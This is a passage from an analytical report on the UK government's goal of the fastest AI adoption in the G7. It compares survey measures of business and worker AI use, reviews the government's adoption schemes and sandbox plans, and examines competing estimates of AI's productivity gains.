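Six weeks before Kendall announced the G7 goal, she wrote to a House of Commons committee about how DSIT would measure its success. She said the department would track "the extent of responsible AI adoption across government", along with business research, investment and other indicators (Kendall, 2025). She did not list a measure of how many businesses used AI.

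Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who answered for DSIT in the House of Lords, came closest to giving a metric after the lecture. In a written answer of 28 April, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), she said DSIT would follow the UK's progress through national and international adoption surveys, adjusting the figures where necessary to make countries comparable. She did not name the surveys, explain the adjustments, or give a starting figure or target date.

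The government published something close to a baseline in June, in its response to the adoption plans it had commissioned from industry. It said British business adoption was comparable with that of Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium, and put the UK in the top 10 to 15 countries worldwide for adoption by individuals. Of those three countries, only Germany is in the G7, and the government gave no adoption rate for any of them or for the UK. At the summit that day Kendall called the goal "well within our grasp", but neither she nor Reeves explained how they would know when the UK had reached it.

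A month later, MPs questioned three ministers about AI at a hearing for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Liam Byrne, the chair, asked whether the government mainly wanted to expand the digital sector, keep all eight priority sectors at the cutting edge, or raise productivity in the rest of the economy. He summed up the reply as "We are figuring it out", and the business minister Blair McDougall accepted that there was "an element of that". The choice affects how adoption is measured, because a government focused on its leading sectors would count different firms from one trying to help the least productive.

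### Two meanings of "fastest"

The fastest adopter could be the country where the highest share of firms or workers use AI, or the one where that share is rising most quickly, and ministers have used both meanings. In the answer about surveys, Lloyd described the aim as becoming the "leading adopter" in the G7, which suggests the highest level. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), used the same words in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from June. But in another answer on 28 April, Lloyd (2026) spoke of "the fastest rate of AI adoption", as Reeves had in the lecture, which suggests speed. Narayan also spoke of speed in an interview for PoliticsHome's *AI minister Kanishka Narayan*, saying Britain could move at "a pace that's way quicker than the United States".

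Speed can also be calculated in percentage points or in relative terms. Suppose that the share of firms using AI rises from 12% to 35% in one country and from 5% to 15% in another over the same period. The first country is faster in percentage points, gaining 23 to the second's 10, but the second is faster in relative terms, even though 85% of its firms still do not use AI, because its share triples while the first country's rises to 2.9 times its starting level.

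Relative growth favours countries that start from a low base. A country where 5% of firms use AI can triple its adoption if another 10% of its firms start using it, but tripling is impossible for a country already at 35%.

Whether the UK or the EU adopted AI faster also depends on how growth is measured. BICS put AI use among UK businesses at 12% in September 2023 and 35% in June 2026, an average rise of 8.4 percentage points a year. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that use among EU firms with at least 10 employees rose from 8% in early 2023 to 20% in early 2025, or 6 points a year. In relative terms, however, EU adoption grew by 58% a year and UK adoption by 48%. The periods and survey questions differ, so neither calculation settles which was faster.

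The level of adoption is a more useful measure than its growth rate, because the productivity gain Reeves wanted depends on how much work people do with AI. Italy's adoption could grow the fastest in the G7 for several years and still be lower than Britain's.

### The figures side by side

Three international sources cover part of the G7: the worker surveys by Bick and colleagues, the survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, and an official survey of firms coordinated by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The table also includes the main official business surveys in the UK and the US.

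| Measure and population | Date | US | UK | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Jan–Feb 2026 | 43% | 36% | below UK | below UK | 26% |
| Share of all working hours spent using generative AI | Jan–Feb 2026 | 5.2% | about half the US share | under a third of the US share | under a third of the US share | under a third of the US share |
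| Firms using AI, according to senior executives | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 78% | 71% | 65% | – | – |
| Firms with 10 or more employees using any AI (Eurostat) | early 2025 | 34% (projection) | – | 26% | below Germany | below Germany |
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services (Eurostat and US Census Bureau) | early 2025 | 7% | – | below US | – | below US |
| Firms of all sizes using AI in any business function (US Census Bureau) | late 2026 | about 25% | – | – | – | – |
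| Firms with 10 or more employees using any AI (BICS) | June 2026 | – | 35% | – | – | – |

The first three rows are comparable across countries, because the researchers asked the same questions in each one. In the Eurostat row, Germany, France and Italy are comparable with one another, but the American figure is an estimate. The comparison of firms that use AI in production is approximate, since Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms and the Census Bureau includes them. The last two rows are not comparable with each other.

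### Workers

The worker surveys are the best available test of the pledge because they cover five G7 countries. Bick and colleagues surveyed people online in the US, the UK, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, first in May and June 2025 and again in January and February 2026. About 5,000 people in each country took part in the first round and 3,000 in the second. Participants were aged 18 to 67 (18 to 63 in France) and had worked in the previous week. The researchers asked whether people used generative AI for their job, defining it as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts and giving examples such as ChatGPT.

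The participants came from a commercial panel, so they may be more comfortable with technology than other workers. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's workforce, and the resulting adoption rates were similar to those in a Eurostat survey of households. They regard their figures as a minimum, because people who read AI-written summaries above search results may not count that as using AI.

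The UK ranked first among the six European countries and second overall, behind the US. The US lead of almost seven points is too large to be due to sampling error.

The US also had a larger rise than the UK between the two rounds, at 3.6 points. Adoption in Germany, France and Italy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. With samples of this size, chance alone could move each country's change by about two points in either direction, so these three rises may not be real. Changes over eight months are a weak basis for ranking countries by speed. Focaldata's *Workforce AI Tracker* (2026), produced with the Financial Times, may provide a better one for Britain and America, since the polling company planned to survey workers in both countries every month.

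If American adoption kept growing by about 5.5 percentage points a year, it would reach roughly 60% in early 2029. British adoption would have to grow by nearly eight points a year to match it by then.

The UK is further behind in how much time workers spend using AI. Bick and colleagues asked AI users how many days they had used it in the past week and for how long each day, then compared the answers with their working hours. American workers, including those who don't use AI, spent an average of 5.2% of their working hours using it. The St. Louis Fed, where one of the economists works, puts the British share at roughly half that. In a 40-hour week, this is about two hours in the US and one in the UK.

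The difference arises partly because more Americans use AI and partly because American users spent more of their working time with it, about 12% compared with about 7% for British users. If British users kept to their present habits, nearly three-quarters of UK workers would have to use AI for the country to match the American share of hours. Fernandes (2026), the dean of Durham University's business school, argued in *Can the UK achieve the fastest AI adoption in the G7* that success depends on how effectively businesses, public services and regions embed AI in what they do. On that view, hours are a better test than the number of users.

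Bick and colleagues estimated that differences in workers' age, education, occupation, industry and firm size account for 55% of the US lead over the six European countries, on average. Together with differences in whether employers encouraged staff to use AI, they account for nearly all of it. Workers whose employers provided AI tools were also much more likely to use AI, but employer training was not a strong predictor.

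These are correlations, and employers may encourage AI because their staff already use it. But if encouragement does raise use, British managers could narrow the gap fairly soon, whereas the country's mix of industries and occupations changes slowly.

### Executives

Yotzov and colleagues asked senior executives, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, the same questions at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They worked with central banks, including the Bank of England, to get more executives to reply. The UK ranked second in AI adoption among the three G7 countries surveyed, seven percentage points behind the US and six ahead of Germany.

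The ranking of countries is more reliable than the percentages. The figure for Germany is 65% in the survey of executives but 26% in Eurostat's, although both surveys gave firms a list of AI technologies to choose from. Yotzov and colleagues suggest that senior executives know more about AI use across their firms than the people who usually answer government surveys. Bick and colleagues doubt that this explains the German gap, because Eurostat's survey is aimed at the managers responsible for technology.

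They offer two other explanations. Large firms seem to be over-represented, at least in the American sample, where about 30% of firms have 100 or more employees, compared with roughly 2% of all US firms. Executives were also asked about their own use of AI before they were asked about their firm's, so some may have answered the second question based on their own use. If the British sample contains fewer large firms than the American one, the UK could also look further behind than it is.

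The UK would need to gain more than seven percentage points to overtake the US on this measure, and the US could gain at most 22 before reaching 100%. Across the four countries, executives expected the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75% within three years. A lead in the share of firms using any AI will matter less as more countries approach 100%.

### Official business surveys

Eurostat's 2025 survey covered 157,000 firms with at least 10 employees. Firms reported whether they used any of eight AI technologies, from speech recognition to autonomous robots. Of the three G7 members included, Germany had much higher adoption than France and Italy. The 2025 figures do not include the UK.

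BICS is the closest British substitute, because its headline figure also covers firms with 10 or more employees and it also gives them a list of technologies. If British adoption rose in a straight line between 2023 and 2026, BICS would have shown about 24% in early 2025. That is slightly below Germany's 26% and supports the government's claim that the two are comparable.

The figures do not support the government's comparison with the Netherlands. About 34% of Dutch firms already used AI in early 2025, a level British firms reached in mid-2026. The government may have compared recent British figures with older Dutch ones. BICS could also understate British adoption by Eurostat's standard, since it covers a shorter list of technologies. Asking British firms Eurostat's questions would show where the UK stands.

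The American figures are harder to compare because the US Census Bureau was still asking a narrower question in early 2025, about whether firms used AI in production. That year, 7% of firms said yes. Among European countries, only Sweden and Austria had a higher share, so the US was ahead of Germany and Italy. Eurostat had no figure for France.

Bick and colleagues used this 7% to estimate how many American firms used AI for any purpose. European countries where many firms use AI in production also tend to have many firms using it for other purposes, such as marketing or accounts. They applied that relationship to the US and projected a figure of 34%, assuming that American firms divide their AI use between these purposes much as European firms do.

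But in November 2025, only 17% of American firms answered yes to the Census Bureau's broader question. Bick and colleagues think this understates American adoption by Eurostat's standard. The Census Bureau asks a single general question about the previous two weeks, and it found higher adoption when firms were given a detailed list of technologies. Firm size does not explain the discrepancy, because a similar gap remains among firms with at least 10 employees.

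By December 2026 about a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. BICS had found a higher share in the UK six months earlier, even among firms with fewer than 10 employees. These figures put the UK ahead of the US, but the US is still well ahead if the American question misses as many users as Bick and colleagues' projection implies. The adjustments that Lloyd promised could therefore decide which country comes first, and DSIT would need to publish its method for others to check the result.

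Official surveys are more useful for comparing speed, because each country's figures can be set against its own earlier ones. American adoption rose by about eight percentage points in the year to December 2026, close to the UK's average of 8.4 points a year in BICS since 2023. In the government's own survey, however, British adoption rose by 16 points in a year. The UK is therefore adopting AI either about as fast as the US or about twice as fast, depending on which British survey is right.

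### Usage data and small firms

The government's claim that the UK is in the top 10 to 15 countries for individual AI adoption comes from international comparisons published by Microsoft and Anthropic, two American AI companies. This worldwide rank does not show the UK's position in the G7, because any of the other six members could rank above it.

Measures of individual adoption may also overstate the UK's standing if they include private use. Bick and colleagues found that use outside work is more common than use at work and varies less between countries. Americans are between 18% and 68% more likely than workers in the six European countries to use AI for their jobs, but only 11% to 41% more likely to use it outside work. The UK could rise in such a ranking because more people used chatbots for tasks like planning holidays, even if businesses didn't change how they worked.

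Intuit's survey puts the UK ahead of the US in AI adoption among small firms, Business Quarter reported in October 2026. But Intuit's payment records show that the share of businesses paying for standalone AI tools was roughly the same in each of its markets.

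## How the government is trying to raise adoption

The most common reason British businesses give for not using AI is that they see no use for it. In the government's 2025 survey, 71% said a barrier was that they had not identified a use for AI, and 60% cited limited skills and expertise. Technopolis Group, which worked on the survey, reports that 80% of businesses neither used AI nor planned to. In 2026, 38% still considered AI irrelevant to them.

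Some firms may be right not to make AI a priority. A scaffolding firm with four employees might save an hour a month by using a chatbot for its invoices, and its owner could reasonably have more important things to do. The pledge of the fastest adoption in the G7 gives the government a reason to persuade such firms anyway, even if it could raise productivity more by concentrating on firms with more to gain.

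The ONS asks businesses what has prevented or delayed their use of AI in the previous three months. In June 2026, 41% of those with 10 or more employees reported no barrier. This group includes businesses that already use AI without difficulty, so the figure does not measure how many could easily adopt it but have not. Others may never have wanted AI, although they could also answer that they had not tried it. The ONS left that reply out of its published breakdown.

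Of the barriers businesses did report, lack of expertise was one of the most common, cited by about 18% of those with 100 to 249 employees. Between 7% and 14% cited cost, depending on their size. Fewer mentioned regulation, employees' concerns or a shortage of suitable products. Skills are a particular problem for newcomers. DSIT found that only a third of the businesses that planned to use AI in 2025 felt ready to do so, while just over half of existing users felt ready to use it more.

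Regulation came up far more often in the evidence sent to the government's Technology Adoption Review in 2025, where nearly 60% of responses mentioned uncertainty about policy or rules. But people who reply to a government consultation are more likely than other managers to have a complaint about regulation, so the ONS figures are a better guide to the typical business.

### Showing businesses what AI is for

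Ministers announced most of their measures at the AI Adoption Summit on 8 June 2026. The "centrepiece", according to techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package*, was a set of plans by the AI Champions, whom the government had appointed from industry to promote AI in their own sectors. The Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) contains six plans, covering advanced manufacturing, clean energy, the creative industries, digital technology, life sciences, and professional and business services.

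The plans mainly address the difficulty of finding a use for AI. Katie Gallagher, the champion for digital technology, is working with techUK on a library of examples from the industry. Chris Dungey, the champion for manufacturing, proposed "AI Lighthouse Factories", which would use AI throughout their operations and show their suppliers how it works. A car parts maker could then see what AI-scheduled maintenance costs and saves in a real factory before paying for it.

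These are independent recommendations, and the government did not adopt them as policy. It welcomed them, expected its new funding to support the leading proposals, and promised to meet the champions every quarter. The clean energy plan was interim. A fuller review of AI in the electricity networks was due in summer 2026, and the government planned to publish a strategy for AI in clean energy by the end of the year, according to the UK government's *AI Champions adoption plans summaries*. The 16 November update corrected figures in the creative industries plan and added no new measures.

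Innovate UK's BridgeAI programme is for businesses that want proof before they spend money. It pairs a business with a British AI company, and the two can apply together for a grant from a £100 million fund to test a tool in the business's daily operations. A factory, for instance, could try software that predicts machine failures and measure whether its machines stop less often. This suits the small firms in Enterprise Nation's survey, which named cost, skills and the need for proof as their main barriers. But BridgeAI will focus on the government's priority sectors, so a restaurant or a haulier may not qualify. And because the suppliers are British, a business that would do better with an American product gets no help to test it.

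In June the government announced "over £200 million" for adoption, spread across several schemes. The largest it named, apart from a training programme for young people called TechFirst, is BridgeAI, at £100 million. The government also listed £20 million for an Early Careers Jobs Alliance, in which employers and unions will rethink entry-level jobs, and £4 million to expand a scholarship programme. These three come to £124 million. TechFirst has £200 million, which would take the total to £324 million, so the government probably counted it separately. If so, it did not itemise at least £76 million of the package.

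### Training workers

The government is trying to address the lack of expertise through AI Skills Boost, which offers free online courses to every adult in the UK and aims to train ten million workers by 2030. It had delivered over 1.7 million courses by April 2026. One person can take several, so the number of workers trained was at most about 17% of the target and probably lower.

The ONS found that 62% of businesses short of AI expertise were already training or retraining employees, compared with 26% of those with no barriers. But more than half of the workforce had received any AI training in only 11% of businesses with 10 or more employees. Free courses could reach some of the untrained staff, especially in firms too small to organise their own courses.

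It is less clear that training leads people to use AI at work, since employer training did not strongly predict use in the surveys by Bick and colleagues. A clerk who finishes an online course cannot apply it at work if the employer blocks the software.

TechFirst will take even longer to have an effect. It includes AI and technology training for 400,000 young people in the most disadvantaged schools, most of whom will not start work for several years. Pilots of new training routes are planned for the North West and North East of England later in 2026.

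### Data, finance and data centres

Reeves told the summit that businesses in almost every sector lacked access to high-quality data. A drug company, for example, may need patient records that hospitals cannot simply hand over. The champion for life sciences, Dave Hallett, proposed a National Data Pooling Consortium, which would combine data from several sources and let researchers run AI models on NHS records inside secure systems. In June this was still only a proposal. Reeves also cited the Creative Content Exchange, which was still testing how national cultural institutions could share their material on commercial terms. Both projects would mainly help organisations that develop AI or use it for research, rather than businesses that use it for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

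Open Banking is an older example of data sharing that worked on a large scale. It required the largest British banks to provide a common, secure way for customers to share account data with other authorised companies, and it had about 17 million users by April 2026, according to *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026). The content exchange, by contrast, appears to be voluntary.

At the summit, Reeves promised to publish an AI adoption plan for financial services alongside her Mansion House speech on 14 July. The government published the plan that day, although Reeves did not mention it in her speech (Reeves, *Rachel Reeves Mansion House 2026 speech*, 2026). The champions behind the plan were Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, according to techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026).

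About 75% of the financial firms that regulators surveyed for a 2024 report had already adopted AI. In the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), Rees and Dhawan reported that firms liked the existing approach to regulation and did not want separate rules for AI. Firms did complain that guidance was scattered among several regulators and that places in the regulators' testing schemes were hard to get, particularly for small firms. Rees and Dhawan recommended clearer joint guidance and suggested a single support hub.

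They also asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to review the financial advice that general-purpose chatbots give. A bank that gives personal advice has to make sure it suits the customer and is liable if it falls short. The company behind a chatbot has no equivalent duties, so a customer can get help with budgeting or investments from ChatGPT that the bank cannot offer. Other recommendations include a shared record of AI failures and near misses, and a voluntary scheme to assess AI suppliers so that banks don't each have to repeat the same checks.

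The Treasury accepted the recommendations and said it would work with regulators and industry on the next steps, according to Freshfields' *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026). Reeves left office six days after the plan appeared.

AI Growth Zones are less closely tied to adoption. In January 2025 the UK government argued that these areas for data centres could strengthen the AI industry and so support adoption across the economy. The pilot, with the UK Atomic Energy Authority, was to start with a 100-megawatt data centre and grow to 500 megawatts. But neither official survey shows a shortage of computing power among the main barriers to adoption, and an office in Leeds can use a chatbot that runs on servers abroad. The zones' £5 million grants could do more for local adoption if they pay for advice or training. The objection about computing power also applies to the £400 million for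 new AI chips that Reeves mentioned at the summit, which is more about reducing dependence on foreign technology.

### Growth Labs

Growth Labs are for businesses whose new products may break existing rules. They are a type of regulatory sandbox, a supervised test in which a company tries out a product for a limited time. The government has planned two versions, only one of which can change the rules.

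Reeves launched the advisory AI Growth Lab at the June summit. It brings regulators together to explain how current rules apply to new uses of AI, beginning with legal services. A law firm might ask whether it can put a client's confidential papers into an AI tool, or how fully it must be able to explain the tool's output. The regulators can clear up misunderstandings, but they can't use the lab to permit something the rules forbid.

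The stronger version needs an Act of Parliament. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses from July, describes roughly this procedure:

1. The government identifies a law that prevents a promising product from reaching the market, and legislates to create a sandbox.
2. Businesses apply to join, then agree the scope of the test and its safeguards.
3. They try the product under the altered rules, possibly with real customers, while the authorities monitor the results and can pause or stop the test.
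4. The government evaluates the evidence and decides whether to seek a permanent change in the law.

Suppose a rule about pavements prevents a company from using delivery robots. Ministers could suspend the rule in one town for a year, require the company to limit the robots' speed, and record collisions and complaints. If the results were good, they could then propose changing the rule for the whole country, and competitors could use robots too.

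Before the lecture, the government had asked for evidence on an AI Growth Lab, with a deadline of early January 2026. Several EU countries, the US, Japan, Estonia and Singapore had already set up or announced AI sandboxes, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government unveils AI regulation blueprint to spur innovation across the economy*. The King's Speech in May, which sets out the government's planned laws, included the sandbox powers in a Regulating for Growth Bill. At the summit, Reeves said the business secretary would introduce the legislation in the autumn.

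Healey kept the policy when he became Chancellor. On 7 September he promised powers "ready to deploy next year", according to the UK government's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*. But the bill had apparently not reached Parliament by 25 November, when Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) still called it "proposed". Even if the powers took effect at the start of 2027, a year-long test could not lead to a permanent change before 2028.

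Supporters of the bill argue that Parliament changes laws too slowly to keep up with technology. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government said the current system was damaging Britain's competitiveness while countries such as the US and Singapore were speeding up market trials. In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Carr (2026) gives the example of electric scooters, which remain illegal on public roads and pavements years after the transport department proposed a bill to change this. Carr, who spent three years working on proposals for a broader bill about regulators, considers a general sandbox power overdue because the FCA opened its own sandbox a decade ago. Kingman and Vadera would go further and set up a UK Innovation Office by law to oversee trials in every sector and make sure the reforms that follow successful ones are completed.

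The bill may let ministers alter Acts of Parliament without passing a new Act, which lawyers call a Henry VIII power. Carr hopes it will, because ministers could then quickly make successful changes permanent, but that speed also raises a constitutional objection. A House of Lords committee repeatedly criticised the breadth of the powers in an earlier product regulation bill, and the government ended up with narrower ones. If that happens again, a company could complete a successful test and then wait years for a law that lets it expand.

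Carr also expects the bill to make regulation more complicated, because it strengthens regulators' duty to consider growth without removing any of their existing duties. Natural England, the environmental regulator, has at least 400 other obligations. Carr doubts that the stronger duty will change many decisions.

Other critics would keep the plan but change it. Luke Scanlon, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said businesses needed to know who would be liable if something went wrong. If a delivery robot injured a pedestrian while the usual rule was suspended, the victim would need to know whom to sue, and the company would want to know its risk before investing. In the House of Lords, Lord Holmes of Richmond praised the Growth Lab but asked for one AI bill covering every sector instead of separate laws, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

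For most businesses, however, regulation is not the main obstacle. A Growth Lab could make a new product legal, and that product might then spread, but it would not help an owner who sees no use for the AI tools already on sale. A Growth Lab is likely to raise adoption most in law, finance and medicine, where rules restrict what professionals can delegate to software.

### AI inside government

The state can raise adoption directly by using AI in its own work. Reeves told the summit that the Treasury was using AI for routine tasks and had started to introduce AI agents for coding and analysis. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, was expanding its use of generative AI in customer service. Part of the £10 billion for digital technology in the NHS was paying for ambient voice technology, which listens to consultations and drafts the notes so that doctors can spend less time typing.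 Reeves had also cited schools in the Mais lecture.

She gave no figures at the summit for how many public employees used these tools or how much time they saved. The two main business surveys leave out most of the public sector, so they could not provide these figures. If every NHS doctor began using AI tomorrow, surveys of workers would record the change but the business surveys would not. The choice of measure therefore affects whether the government's own efforts count towards the pledge.

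Official guidance that appeared in late September 2026 seemed to contradict the policy. To save energy and money, it advised civil servants to use AI only when necessary, choose smaller models, write as few prompts as possible, keep them short, and consider whether a spreadsheet or search engine would do instead. It added that there was no need to thank a chatbot.

Koopman (2026), in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*, reported on 1 October that Narayan, the AI minister, had ordered a change to the guidance. Narayan accepted that the environment and running costs were important, but said "so is encouraging AI adoption", and announced a review of similar pages. The new version emphasises responsible use and requires civil servants to check AI output for errors and bias, protect sensitive information, and take responsibility for any work they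 do with AI.

The original advice was partly compatible with the pledge. An official who uses a small model for one suitable task a day still counts as an AI user, and avoiding expensive models for simple tasks, such as looking up a postcode, saves public money. But telling people to use AI only when they need it discourages them from experimenting, and staff often find useful applications by trying a tool on ordinary work. The advice was therefore more likely to limit how extensively officials use AI than how many of them use it.

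### Evidence that the measures work

The evidence for this approach is mixed. In June the government argued that schemes for particular sectors work better than general ones, because barriers differ between industries and between large and small firms. Those differences do not show that sector schemes are better at removing the barriers.

The evidence is better for letting businesses learn from one another. A DSIT-supported review of research on technology adoption found that schemes with a peer group had generally been effective in the UK and abroad. The review covered advanced technologies in general, so the finding may not fully apply to AI. Among the new measures, it is more relevant to visits to lighthouse factories, where a manager can question someone who has faced the same problem, than to an online library of examples.

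Good management may matter more than either. The best-managed British firms are about ten times as likely to adopt AI as others, according to government and ONS research. But well-run firms may also have more money or better-educated staff, which could explain the correlation. If management is the cause, training managers could raise adoption more than teaching their employees to use chatbots. Several of the champions proposed programmes for leaders as well as workers.

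Greater use of AI will not necessarily bring the productivity gains Reeves wanted. Re:State's *From ambition to action*, a think tank's account of a discussion with Narayan at the 2026 Labour conference, describes a "significant gap" between individuals' use of AI and real improvements in productivity. To close that gap, businesses would need to build AI into their processes, which takes more investment than a free course or a chatbot subscription.

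AI adoption was already rising quickly before the June measures, so a further rise will not show that they worked. Officials would need to compare businesses that received help with similar ones that did not. BridgeAI suits this comparison because Innovate UK could track both the firms that won grants and those that narrowly missed out. If both groups adopted AI at the same rate, the grants would mostly have paid for tests that businesses would have run anyway.

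## How much growth AI adoption could bring

In October 2026 the government's central estimate was that AI would add £120 billion to the UK's annual output in 2030. The official Budget forecast, published two days later, allowed for at most about a quarter of that. Economists usually calculate such figures by multiplying a few assumptions, including how widely firms will adopt AI.

### The standard calculation

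Economists usually estimate the growth AI could bring by treating the economy as a collection of tasks. They multiply the share of tasks that AI can speed up (known as exposure) by the share of firms that use AI for them and by the improvement on each task. If AI can speed up 40% of tasks, half of firms use it for those tasks, and it raises output on each by 30%, the economy produces 6% more from the same labour and capital (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06).

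Ministers' estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth comes from a version of this calculation. Four economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adapted it from work by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) applies it to each G7 country over ten years.

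To estimate how much AI improves each task, Filippucci and colleagues used experiments in which some workers had AI and others did not. The gains ranged from about 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. Their average of the three most precise results was 30%.

AI could significantly speed up between 50% and 80% of tasks in finance, IT and professional services, compared with about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. The low end of each range is based on the language models of 2023, and the high end adds software built on them. The models of late 2026 can do far more, so even the high end is probably too low. Britain does well on this measure because the five industries most exposed to AI produce about 23% of its output, against about 15% in Germany, Italy and Japan.

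The definition of adoption is much stricter than in most surveys, covering only firms that use AI systematically in their core business. Drafting an occasional email with a chatbot does not count. Filippucci and colleagues had no comparable British data, so they estimated the UK's starting point from its digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. They then projected UK adoption in three scenarios, assuming that AI would spread as slowly as electricity, at the pace of computers and the internet, or as fast as mobile phones. The results range from 30% to about 60% by 2034.

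A simplified example for a whole economy shows how much adoption matters. Suppose that AI raises output on each task by 30% and that no firm uses it at the start. There is one more step, because firms that become more productive also tend to buy more equipment, which raises output per worker further. In the OECD's *Miracle or myth* (2024), an earlier estimate for the US, this step multiplies the gain by about 1.5. The extra growth in output per worker, averaged over ten years, is then:

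| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 30% of firms adopt | 60% of firms adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 points a year | 0.8 points a year |
| 50% | 0.7 points a year | 1.3 points a year |

The lowest case gives a gain of about 4% after ten years (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1.5), or 0.4 percentage points a year. The highest case gives 13.5%, or 1.3 points a year. The exposure figures are illustrative, but the results match the two ends of the OECD range for Britain.

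Doubling adoption roughly doubles the gain. But reaching the top of Filippucci and colleagues' range also requires AI to become useful for more tasks, which depends mainly on the companies that develop it. The range runs from slow adoption of more limited AI to fast adoption of more capable AI, so it overstates what faster adoption could achieve alone.

Britain also doesn't need to lead the G7 in AI adoption to achieve the estimated growth. Filippucci and colleagues give the same range for the US and the UK, and a British firm's gain from AI doesn't depend on whether French firms also use it.

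The roughly 3.5% of firms in BICS that use AI extensively are closer to what Filippucci and colleagues mean by adopters than the 35% that use any AI. Putting 35% into this formula would wrongly imply that Britain had already passed the adoption rate that the slow scenario gives for 2034.

Savings on tasks may also not produce equivalent gains across the whole economy. The OECD cites demand, the links between industries, and obstacles to moving workers and capital as reasons. If AI lets accountants do twice as many audits, their clients may not want twice as many. The economy then gets the full benefit only if some accountants find other productive work.

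### From £400 billion to £120 billion

The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 gave a far higher figure, a gain of up to £400 billion by 2030. Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow AI minister, asked the government for the evidence. According to *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026), Narayan replied on 26 October 2026 that the figure came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned from the consultancy Public First. The government had named that report a year earlier in *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025), a document about AI skills.

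Google sells AI, and Search Engine Journal's *Google Predicts £400 Billion Economic Boost From AI In UK* reports that the study examined how Google's own tools and services raise productivity. Public First wrote that AI could create the forecast value "under the right conditions", and said in *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity* that half of the gain depended on getting the workforce to use AI.

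£400 billion is about 13% of UK GDP, which was about £3.05 trillion in 2025–26. To add that much between 2023 and 2030, AI would have to raise growth by about 1.8 percentage points every year, well above the top of the OECD range. Narayan gave a newer government estimate of £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, with £120 billion as the central case, but did not withdraw the £400 billion figure. He called the estimates "hugely uncertain".

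DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* sets out the model behind the new sums. DSIT adjusts the productivity gain for the adoption expected in each year and applies the result to a forecast of GVA. The central estimate is £65 billion above the bottom of the range but only £20 billion below the top. This may be because it follows a medium scenario, and the OECD economists assumed the more capable AI in both their medium and fast scenarios.

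Ministers have given two dates for the same sum. Lloyd told the House of Lords in November 2025 that the gain would be £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, as Narayan did a year later. But at the AI Adoption Summit in June 2026, Reeves said "up to £140 billion" by 2035, and quoted the same percentages. Compounding those percentages on GDP of £3.05 trillion shows which date fits better:

| Extra growth from AI | Added to GDP after five years (2030) | Added to GDP after ten years (2035) |
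|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points a year | about £60 billion | about £125 billion |
| 1.3 points a year | about £200 billion | about £420 billion |

The bottom of the government's range fits 2030 well. The top is lower than simple compounding gives, presumably because DSIT assumes the gains build up as adoption rises instead of arriving in full from the first year. Neither end fits 2035. A gain of £140 billion by then would need only about 0.45 percentage points a year, close to the bottom of the range Reeves quoted. She probably paired the 2030 figure with the OECD's ten-year horizon.

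By the same arithmetic, Britain would reach Google's figure of roughly £400 billion by about 2035 under the OECD's fastest scenario, five years later than the Action Plan said.

All of these estimates compare a Britain that uses AI with one that does not, so they include gains from adoption that would happen without government help. The benefit of the pledge is only the gain from firms adopting AI sooner, or using it more, than they otherwise would.

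### The Budget forecast and other estimates

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that produces the official forecasts, is much more cautious. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October, forecasts that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term. Even if AI had added that much every year from 2025, GDP would be only 1% higher in 2030, a gain of about £30 billion.

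A gain of £120 billion by 2030 would require AI to add nearly 0.8 points a year, about 0.6 more than the OBR assumes. The OBR calculates that productivity growth half a point above its forecast could reduce annual borrowing by around £50 billion by 2030–31. Healey met his main borrowing rule in October by a margin of £15 billion. Being able to count on the government's own central estimate for AI would have given him several times as much room for spending or tax cuts.

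Much of the disagreement is about timing. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported an earlier OBR analysis, which found that AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 0.8 percentage points within ten years. The OBR expected most of the effect in the second half of that period, after the next general election.

Academic economists disagree even more widely, though most of their estimates are for the US. As Filippucci and colleagues note, Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect about one point. World Commerce Review's *Should AI stay or should AI go?* cites a higher estimate by Baily and colleagues, of 1 to 1.5 points a year over 10 to 20 years. The top of that range would match the highest estimates of what computers and the internet added to American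 productivity growth during the 1990s boom.

The share of tasks that firms use AI for could explain the gap. Under the worked example's assumptions, a gain of 0.1 points a year means that firms use AI for only about 2% of all tasks after ten years, while a gain of 1.3 points means they use it for 30%. Acemoglu's estimate could also be low because he expects smaller savings on each task, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

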